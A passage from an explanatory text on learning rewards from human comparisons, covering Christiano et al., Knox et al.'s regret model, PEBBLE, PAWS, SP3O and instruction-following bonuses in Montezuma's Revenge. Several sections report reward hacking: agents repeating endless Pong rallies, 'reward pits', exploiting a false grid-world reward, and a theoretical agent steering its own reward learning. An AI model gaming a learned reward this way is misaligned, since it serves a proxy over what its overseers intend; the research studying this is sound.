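The program trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers. The samples are drawn with replacement, so some answers appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The agent's reward is the average of the three models' rescaled outputs.

This *ensemble* also helps to pick the questions. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each model predict which clip the person will prefer, and sends the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the three models give the first clip a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At least two of them must be wrong, and the person's answer will help to correct them. If all three give 0.5, the program skips the pair because the models agree, even though none of them favours either clip.

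The evidence for this refinement is mixed. In some of the 2017 tasks, agents learned better when the program chose pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no benefit from it and went back to random choice. This may be because the models disagree about behaviour that a good agent would never show, so a person's answer improves the reward model without improving the agent.

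### Results against the hidden reward

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a hand-specified reward and hid it from the agent. They compared training on this true reward, on comparisons by people, and on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always picks the clip with more true reward.

The researchers modified the tasks to hide the reward from the agent. In the standard versions of many tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent can learn a good deal about the goal from that alone. The researchers replaced these endings with penalties in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from feedback. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score. They also dropped the usual penalty for large motor forces from the robot tasks because a person can't see those forces in a video.

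The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though learning was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it gives credit to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful.

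The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones. People had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful than the people's judgements.

The seven Atari games were harder. With synthetic comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, and did so more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never reached that level. In most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers attributed the weaker results with human feedback to mistakes, differences between contractors, and contractors working in bursts, which concentrated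 their answers on a few stages of the agent's development.

In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained the same way beat one trained on the true reward. The true reward comes from overtaking cars, which an agent exploring at random rarely manages. People tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards overtaking, so their answers acted as reward shaping.

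The same habit can do harm. Ibarz and colleagues extended the method to nine Atari games and found that human comparisons did clearly worse than synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors were told to judge only outcomes, but they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The learned rewards then contained what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless. People who approve of promising behaviour can therefore cause the loops described in earlier sections even when they only compare clips and give no scores.

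The 2017 results for human feedback deserve less weight than the paper's other results. Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, whereas the other curves average five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results vary considerably between runs, so the wins on Ant and Enduro and the failure on Qbert could partly be luck. One of the researchers also gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The overall finding is more reliable than the results on individual tasks because it held across most of the 15 tasks.

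### A backflip

Those experiments measure how well comparisons recover a reward that somebody had already written, but the method is meant for tasks that have no written reward. In one such task, Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

A backflip is easy to recognise, but there is no obvious formula for rewarding one. A reward for backward rotation would also reward the Hopper robot for rolling on the ground. A bonus for height might fix that, but the designer would then have to balance rotation, height and a clean landing. Nobody could demonstrate the movement either, since people don't have the Hopper's body.

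The researchers taught two more behaviours in this way. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with the other cars after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the scenery disrupted this. Staying level conflicts with the game's own goal, so the agent must have learned it from the comparisons.

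These demonstrations come closer to testing whether feedback can define a goal than the TAMER experiments, in which trainers worked towards a known score. But the researchers gave all the feedback themselves, and the only evidence of success is that the videos look right.

### Clips, scores and single frames

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered, using synthetic comparisons.

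In one test on the robot tasks, Christiano et al. cut the clips down to a single frame, and agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons. But long clips are less informative per frame than short ones, so the best length depends on how long people take to compare them. With very short clips, people took a while just to understand what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true, to give people some context without wasting their attention.

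Another test replaced the rankings with scores, training the reward model to predict the exact total of the true reward in each clip. These totals were free of errors and contained more information than comparisons, but comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks. This is probably because rewards there vary greatly in size, so a model trained to predict exact totals mostly learns to fit the largest ones. In Atari, where the program had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

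This argument for comparisons is separate from the usual one, which is that people find them easier. The researchers also reported that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring, but they didn't measure the difference.

Comparisons take longer to give than simple labels, so a fair test has to measure feedback by the time people spend giving it. In a test of this kind in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better after 20 minutes of a person's time than agents trained on sparse labels. However, comparisons alone had no obvious effect on how safely the agents behaved.

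### Endless rallies in Pong

In the most instructive test, the only change was that the program collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the reward model then stayed fixed. The agents did badly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same rally forever.

An agent that plays at random misses the ball nearly every time, so clips of its play probably contain many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but hardly anything about scoring. If it predicts −1 for a lost point and about 0 for everything else, an endless rally is the best possible result. The model's predictions were accurate for the clips it had learned from but became misleading once the agent was good enough to return the ball, because the clips had never shown that kind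 of game.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of failure mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They ask what a reward model's low error on the training data implies about the agent's *regret*, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible. The error is an average over the data, but the agent looks for whatever behaviour the model rates most highly rather than sampling its behaviour from the data.

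The grid world shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that one move, bumping into the right-hand edge in the bottom right corner, makes up one in every 1,000 steps in the training data. The reward model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for this move and is correct about everything else. Its average error is only 0.001. But an agent can reach that corner in three moves and then bump into the edge forever, for a predicted return of

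$$0.9^3 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 0.729 \times 10 = 7.29.$$

The route to the goal has a return of 0.59. An agent that maximises the predicted reward will therefore never go to the goal, and its true return is 0, the worst possible.

This would not have happened if the false reward had been below 0.081, because bumping into the edge would then have been worth less than reaching the goal. That threshold corresponds to an average error of about 0.00008. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that if the data cover every state and action, a low enough error always guarantees low regret. But how low it must be depends on the rarest parts of the data, and for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic sets of data that still allow high regret. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for straying from the policy that produced the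 data.

Asking for comparisons throughout training counteracts this because the clips come from the agent's current behaviour. Once the agent starts spending its time in the corner, the clips show it there. A person who sees it bumping into a wall prefers almost any other clip, and the false reward disappears. In Pong, the clips show rallies and won points as soon as the agent can produce them.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing finished reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, even though they had a good reward from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, with the predicted reward climbing while the true score collapsed. With fresh comparisons during training, the score sometimes dropped temporarily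 as the predicted reward rose, but the researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models.

So a learned reward that works for the agent it was trained with may not work for another. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this a relearning failure and point out that many studies can't detect it because they only report how well the original agent did. This is a disadvantage compared with a hand-specified reward, which can be just as exploitable. Anyone can read a hand-specified reward, and it doesn't depend on the history of a particular agent.

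Continuous feedback may also have risks. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that learn a reward while pursuing it, in one uninterrupted run. Such an agent can gain by steering the learning process towards a reward that is easy to earn. This is a theoretical concern for the small agents in Atari and the robot simulations, where the failures researchers have observed come from too little feedback during training.

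### Fewer comparisons since 2017

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing power to train an Atari agent. But that cost recurs with every new task, and a person provides little information per hour. Each comparison conveys at most one bit, apart from ties, and Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at a few hundred bits per hour.

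Their own remedy was to add demonstrations by an expert player, which the agent imitates before the comparisons begin. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 synthetic comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress without demonstrations, because an agent that never finds good behaviour by chance produces no good clips to compare.

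*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) dealt with the poor early clips in another way. Before anyone gives feedback, the agent gets a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied movements instead of random twitching. PEBBLE also reuses old experience, recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. This removes the original reason for avoiding algorithms that learn from stored experience.

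PEBBLE matched the performance of training on the true reward in three walking and running tasks using 1,400 synthetic comparisons, while a version of the 2017 method fell short. PEBBLE also taught the Hopper to backflip from 50 human comparisons, compared with 900 for the 2017 method. However, the researchers judged the clips themselves in both cases, and nobody compared the two backflips by a common standard.

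PEBBLE also improved on the standard hand-written reward function for Walker, a simulated robot. Under that function, Walker earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. When trained with PEBBLE on 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs.

Most of these savings were measured with synthetic answers that contain no mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated teachers that are more like people. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and others skip bad pairs, declare ties or give most weight to the end of a clip. PEBBLE and the 2017 method both coped well with skipped pairs and ties, which even helped in one hard task, but both often did poorly when some answers were wrong. Claims about label efficiency therefore need checking against the source of the labels. Researchers still simulate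 labels; Nabail and colleagues, for example, generated theirs from the true reward.

In 2026, the methods that use the fewest comparisons also start with other information. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ten comparisons per task. Its agent learns from a stored collection of earlier behaviour, labelled with the learned reward, and doesn't explore. The method picks pairs on which its models disagree about the value of a whole course of behaviour, so it asks less about details that don't affect the best policy. This rule beat both random choice and choosing by disagreement between reward models in all seven tasks. The latter beat random choice in only three.

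Ten comparisons did not do all the work, however. As a check, Yang and colleagues also trained agents on the same stored behaviour with every reward set to zero:

| Robot-arm task | Score with all rewards zero | Score with ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 102.2 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 78.5 |
| Push a coffee cup | 7.6 | 59.4 |

The comparisons added almost nothing to what the agent learned from the stored behaviour in the first task, but they accounted for most of the improvement in the last two.

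*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs no human comparisons on the new task. People first judge 100 pairs of clips in each of a few related tasks, such as pressing a button or closing a drawer. The program learns what the preferred behaviour has in common across these tasks, then generates its own judgments for the new task by matching clips from it to the old ones. The resulting agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward, and sometimes better. When the old and new tasks involved different robots, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. People still have to judge the first few hundred pairs, but the human effort no longer grows with every task. The method should work less well for a goal like the backflip, which goes against what people usually prefer in a robot.

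Other researchers try to get more out of each answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) ask about the parts of the task that the person's earlier teaching left unclear, and tell the person what to look for. In simulation, better targeting improved results by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watch two videos of a real robot, name the qualities they care about in their own words, and compare the videos on each quality. As the robot improves, people name different qualities, so each round of answers addresses its current faults.

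## What people compare when they choose between clips: the regret experiment (Knox et al., 2022)

In most studies, people say which clip they prefer without naming the quality they are judging, so the program has to assume what the choice depends on. Christiano and colleagues assumed that it depends on the sum of the rewards within each clip, and most later methods, including Soft-TAC, also compare sums. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption against the alternative that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is the shortfall from optimal behaviour.

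### Two models of a choice

Suppose that every move in the grid world earns a reward of −1, that the episode ends at the goal and that there is no discounting. Two clips both start in the top left corner, three moves from the goal. In the first, the agent moves right three times and reaches the goal. In the second, it moves down three times and ends up six moves away. Most people would surely choose the first clip, even though the rewards in each add up to −3 and a person who judged by the sum would have no preference.

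Regret explains that choice. The best possible return from the top left corner is −3, and the first clip achieves it, so its regret is 0. In the second clip, the agent has received −3 and needs at least 6 more moves to reach the goal, so its best possible total is −9. Its regret is 6, because each of its three wrong moves adds 1 for the move itself and 1 for undoing it.

The summed-reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section in a shorter form:

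$$P_{\text{sum}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\Big( \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t) \Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The regret model has the same shape but a different quantity inside:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big( V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big)$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\big( \text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1) \big)$$

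$V^*$ is the expected return from a state, and $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking an action in that state, if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. Each term in the regret is therefore an advantage with its sign reversed. COACH also interprets feedback as an advantage, but measures it against the agent's current policy instead of the optimal one. For the two clips above, the first formula gives a probability of 0.5 that a person prefers the first clip, and the second gives about 0.998.

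If nothing in the task depends on chance, the values of the intermediate states cancel and the regret becomes

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big( \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \Big).$$

So regret depends on the summed reward and on how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that stops just before the crash. In another clip, a car that was about to hit the wall only scrapes it. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second shows better driving. The two models also differ in games such as chess, where every clip that stops before the end has a sum of zero.

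The regret model also fits the Enduro result, in which people preferred clips that showed progress towards overtaking.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the episode. A move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells contain a coin worth 1 or a roadblock that costs 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. People drove the van themselves before judging any clips.

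Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers had designed the game so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best route usually hard to work out, which makes it a demanding test for a model based on optimal behaviour.

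They gave both models the true reward and measured how well each predicted choices that had not been used to fit its scale. The measure was the cross-entropy loss, on which lower is better:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 is what a model would get by always giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%. (Part of the loss is unavoidable, since no model can score below 0.69 on a pair that the person called a tie.)

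In a second, more direct analysis, the researchers took pairs of clips whose sums differed by the same amount, so the sums could not explain why people chose differently. Choices still varied with how much the van's situation had improved or worsened between the start and end of each clip, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. People were therefore responding to something the summed-reward model leaves out.

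Knox and colleagues then tested whether the better model leads to better agents. They split the preferences into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each set under each model, and computed the best policy for that reward. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often when the training sets had between 18 and 90 preferences, and both models always produced them with about 180 or more.

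The design of this comparison favored the summed-reward model. After the first round of data collection, that model produced policies worse than random movement, so the researchers collected a second round solely to help it.

The main limitation is that people had learned the reward function before they chose between clips. Researchers need a known reward to calculate either quantity, but the experiment can't show how people choose when the goal is vague, as it was for the backflip.

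### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose a program had unlimited comparisons, covering every possible pair of clips, from people whose choices followed one of the models exactly. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if any reward that fits such data perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the summed-reward model can fail in three ways.

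The first is that a reward learned from sums has no fixed zero point. If a move in the grid world earned 1 instead of costing 1, people who judged by sums would give the same answers, but the agent would never enter the goal. People who judged by regret would answer differently, because moving away from the goal is a mistake only when moves cost 1.

The second concerns risk. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that has an even chance of winning some prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 and not if it is 9. A person who judges one-step clips by their total reward always ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing for either prize, so the program can't learn from the ranking whether to gamble.

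People make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, so their occasional errors would reveal the size of the prize. Under the formula for $P_{\text{sum}}$, however, a person would prefer playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 when it is 9, which is too rare for any realistic study to measure.

A person who judges by regret ranks the decision instead of the outcome. They prefer both the winning and the losing gamble to playing safe when the prize is 11, and prefer playing safe to both when the prize is 9. These rankings can be used to work out what the agent should do, but not which result of the gamble was the good one, because both gamble clips show the same decision and have the same regret.

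The third failure is that one-step clips contain no information about the discount factor if people judge by sums, because each sum is then a single reward and discounting affects only later ones. Knox and colleagues point out that this is the usual situation when developers train language models on human preferences.

Even perfect regret data do not recover the exact reward. Adding a potential-based shaping term changes $V^*$ and $Q^*$ in a state by the same amount, so every advantage, and therefore every choice, stays the same. This is harmless for training, but it would matter to someone reading the reward to find out what people value.

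### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that methods based on summed reward have worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. These methods fit a function whose sums over the clips account for people's choices. When the choices depend on regret, that function is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$. The methods then treat it as a reward and train an agent on it.

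In the grid world where each move has a reward of −1, the learned "reward" would be 0 for a move towards the goal, −2 for a move away and −1 for bumping into an edge. An agent can learn the right behaviour from these values, even though they are not the reward that people had in mind. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and any worse action has a negative advantage. Whatever the discount factor, the highest possible return is therefore 0, and the agent gets it only by choosing an optimal action every time.

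The function is also easy to learn from, because each reward already shows whether the action was a mistake. Adding Ng and colleagues' shaping term to the true reward, with $V^*$ as the potential, gives exactly this function. In tests on 100 grid worlds, agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons than from the true reward.

Reinforcement learning is unnecessary here, since an agent could take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, much as a TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. This would also avoid a problem that arises when the learned values are used as rewards. Their zero point is again arbitrary, so the best action in a state may have a value above or below 0. If every value in the grid world were 1.5 too high, the agent would receive 0.5 each time it bumped into an edge, and it could keep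 doing so forever. The error would not affect an agent that only compares the actions available in one state.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and the two ways of using the learned function led to different performance in 75 of them. In 73 of those, the researchers could tell which would do better from whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop and whether the optimal policy ends the episode. A partial remedy is to let clips continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, which gives the program a fixed reference point.

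All the comparisons in this study were simulated using the regret model. The study therefore explains why summed-reward methods would work if people judged by regret, but adds no evidence that people judge this way.

### Knowing what the best behaviour is

A person can only judge by regret if they have some idea of the best behaviour, and in a difficult task they may not. Knox et al. (2022) acknowledge this and say they expect people to deviate from any simple model.

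The program has a similar problem, because calculating regret under a candidate reward requires the optimal policy for that reward, and the candidate changes at every step of the fitting. For the delivery game, Knox and colleagues worked out in advance what a collection of policies would encounter (how many coins, brick cells and so on). The program could then quickly find the best of these policies for any set of weights and use its value as a stand-in for $V^*$. This was feasible for a reward with six weights. They did not try it with a neural network as the reward model, and they warn that choosing suitable policies may be hard in complex tasks.

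The delivery game also contained no chance, so the experiment could not separate regret from a third possibility, that people judge by the *change in expected return*:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

The change in expected return equals the regret with its sign reversed when outcomes don't depend on chance. Otherwise, it also includes good and bad luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision and counts as regret even if the ticket wins, but the win greatly raises the buyer's expected return.

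### Teaching people to fit the model

If a model fits people badly, another option is to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They aimed to leave people's idea of a good delivery alone and to influence only how they turned it into a choice between clips. They compared each group with a control group that had no such guidance:

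| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the sum or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in the delivery game, then tested people on a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already have the reward. Training is more practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not keep doing so in the new game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. They reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to add up rewards, and the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game the regret model already fitted people given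 no guidance better than the summed-reward model fitted people trained to follow it.

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to make people judge by summed reward, and with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to make them judge by regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people judge by the change in expected return moved them significantly closer to judging by regret instead.

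These small effects are consistent with the choices of Ibarz and colleagues' contractors, who favoured promising behaviour although they were in effect told to judge by summed reward. Instructions alone may not be enough to make people choose as the formula assumes.

The rewards learned from the influenced choices were usually better than those learned from the control group's. An exception was the group trained to add up rewards in the original game. Their choices fitted the summed-reward model closely, but the rewards learned from them were worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to what such comparisons leave undetermined. Fitting the assumed model is therefore not enough if the model leaves out information the agent needs. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of preference, since preferences based on summed reward can show that winning a lottery is better than losing,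 and those based on regret can show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### PAWS: one judgement for the whole clip

Under either model, a comparison only constrains a clip's total. If a three-step clip has a total advantage of −3, each step could be worth −1, or the first could be worth −3 and the others 0. Most methods still train the agent on the value of each step. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that these values are unreliable because the network was trained only to get the totals right.

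PAWS fits an advantage function to the comparisons, as the regret model suggests, but uses only its total for each clip. The agent learns by imitating a stored collection of clips, and every action in a clip $\tau$ gets the same weight:

$$w(\tau) \propto \exp\Big( \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_t A(s_t, a_t) \Big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a clip whose total is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more the agent concentrates on the best clips instead of imitating all of them evenly.

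Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. With 500 comparisons, it succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 73.5% for the best other method and 57% for plain imitation. With 50 comparisons, it led the best other method by less than two percentage points. A version that used the same kind of advantage function one step at a time reached only 63% to 67% with 500 comparisons, which supports the argument about totals.

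The labels in these tests came from a trained expert policy, which ranked clips by how likely it would have been to take the same actions. For this type of policy, this is equivalent to ranking them by advantage, so the labels matched the assumption built into PAWS. In a smaller test, ten people from outside the research team supplied the labels, each making 50 comparisons on two of the tasks. PAWS opened a door 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the next-best method. On the button-pressing task, it led by only two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

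Giving every action in a clip the same weight works best when the actions are about equally good, not a mix of good and bad. The stored clips met this condition because each came from a single policy that was good, bad or somewhere in between.

### SP3O: no reward model

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object to the regret model because evaluators may not know the optimal policy. They assume instead that a person adds up the rewards in a clip and then estimates what will follow if the agent keeps behaving the same way. This model accounts for where the clip ends, but the person only has to extrapolate from what they are watching.

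SP3O also does without a reward model. The program puts the same pair of clips to an evaluator many times, or to many evaluators, and turns the share of votes into a difference in return. If 73% prefer the first clip, for example, the difference is

$$\log \frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

The program then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, by an amount that depends on this difference. Judgements of very short clips depend almost entirely on the evaluator's guess about the future, but evaluators can judge fewer pairs of longer clips in the same viewing time.

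Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots against three other methods that have no reward model. In the longest episodes, SP3O did best on all three robots with at least one choice of clip length. They also used SP3O to make a language model's output less toxic, and it did better than one other method and about as well as another.

None of the labels came from people. In the language-model test, a toxicity classifier made the comparisons. The robot labels came from the true reward, and the simulated evaluator's guess about the future was based on what the agent went on to do, so the tests don't show whether people can make such guesses.

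Collecting this feedback from people would also take far too long. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, the robot test works out at 4.5 million answers (900 pairs per update, 50 answers per pair and 100 updates). Christiano and colleagues needed 5,500 for an Atari game. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O is suitable only where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using AI feedback.

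### Reasons attached to choices

Another way to reduce the guesswork is to ask people why they made a choice. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated robot that drives across rough ground to a goal. People picked the better of two clips and ticked their reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons:

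$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{choice}} + 0.2\, L_{\text{reasons}} + 0.001\, L_{\text{size}}$$

The last term penalises rewards that are very large or that change abruptly from one step to the next. The choice term still assumes that people compare summed rewards. The reasons help by training the network to represent the features people mention.

The labels were human, with 350 annotated pairs. Nayak and colleagues added the learned reward to a hand-written one with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, then measured how often the robot reached the goal without a collision:

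| What the reward model learned from | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Adding reasons to choices improved the results, but so did the penalty, which requires no extra work from anyone. With the penalty in place, adding reasons helped at one weight and hurt at the other. Three people who compared the robots' routes without knowing which method had produced them reached similar conclusions. Reasons roughly doubled or tripled the approval rate compared with choices alone, but the penalty by itself did at least as well.

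The reasons came from a fixed list, so people could explain a choice only in terms that the designers had already thought of.

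## Rewarding an agent for following English instructions (Kaplan et al., 2017)

Approvals, comparisons and ticked reasons all come after the agent has done something, which is a weakness in tasks where an untrained agent does nothing worth judging. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that to score any points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left past an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. A deep Q-network (DQN), the first type of agent to learn many Atari games from the screen alone, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

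Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. If an agent moving at random had a 50% chance of making an acceptable move at each decision, it would reach the key about once in $2^{70}$ (roughly $10^{21}$) attempts.

Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a list of English instructions for the game it was playing. The agent earned a bonus for each instruction it completed, on top of the game's own points.

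### Checking whether an instruction is fulfilled

To pay the bonus, the program has to tell from the screen whether the agent has done what the sentence asks. Kaplan and colleagues trained a neural network for this before the agent started to play. One half of the network turns a pair of game frames into a vector $v$ of ten numbers, and the other half turns a sentence into a vector $u$ of the same length. Training adjusts both halves until the dot product

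$$u \cdot v = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_{10} v_{10}$$

is positive when the frames fulfil the instruction and negative when they don't. A network that maps different kinds of input to comparable vectors in this way is called a *multimodal embedding*.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and a pair of frames had the vector (3, 2). If "climb down the ladder" is (1, 0), "go to the right side of the room" is (0, 1) and "climb up the ladder" is (−1, 0), the dot products are 3, 2 and −3. The frames fulfil the first two instructions but not the third.

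A common alternative is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. Kaplan and colleagues rejected it because several sentences can be true of the same frames. In the example, "climb down the ladder" has a cosine similarity of 0.83. If the second number in the frame vector rose from 2 to 4, nothing about the ladder would have changed and the dot product would still be 3, but the cosine similarity would fall to 0.6.

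Kaplan et al. first tried the network on Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A version that ignored word order did barely better than guessing from how often each sentence was true. It couldn't distinguish "The ball is to the right of the paddle" from "The paddle is to the right of the ball", since both contain the same words. Versions that took word order into account had an error rate of about 4%.

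The agent then learns to play with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that runs many copies of the game in parallel. If $k$ is the number of the current instruction, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = \text{points}_t + \begin{cases} b & \text{if } u_k \cdot v_t > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the dot product is positive, the agent receives the bonus $b$ and the program moves on to instruction $k + 1$. Kaplan and colleagues describe the bonus as small but don't give its size.

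The policy receives both vectors as input, together with four recent frames. It needs the instruction because the bonus depends on what was instructed. Going left from the same spot may earn a bonus under one instruction and nothing under another, so an agent that received only the frames could not predict its reward.

The agent earns one bonus for each instruction on the list before the program moves to the next, so it can't collect bonuses by pacing back and forth, as it can with a trainer's approvals. But because the order is fixed, if the agent finds another route, or the network fails to detect a completed instruction, the agent earns no further bonuses until it satisfies the current instruction.

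### Seven instructions to the key

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the method with seven instructions for the first room. None of them describes the button presses, which the agent has to discover:

1. "Climb down the ladder." The agent has to hold down the same arrow key all the way.
2. "Jump to the rope." Walking off the platform is fatal.
3. "Go to the right side of the room." This takes another jump, from the rope to a platform.
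4. "Climb down the ladder." The agent can reuse what it learned on the first ladder.
5. "Go to the left side of the room." A skull blocks the way and kills on contact, though the instruction doesn't mention it.
6. "Climb up the ladder." The agent took longer to learn this than climbing down.
7. "Get the key." This earns the first points from the game.

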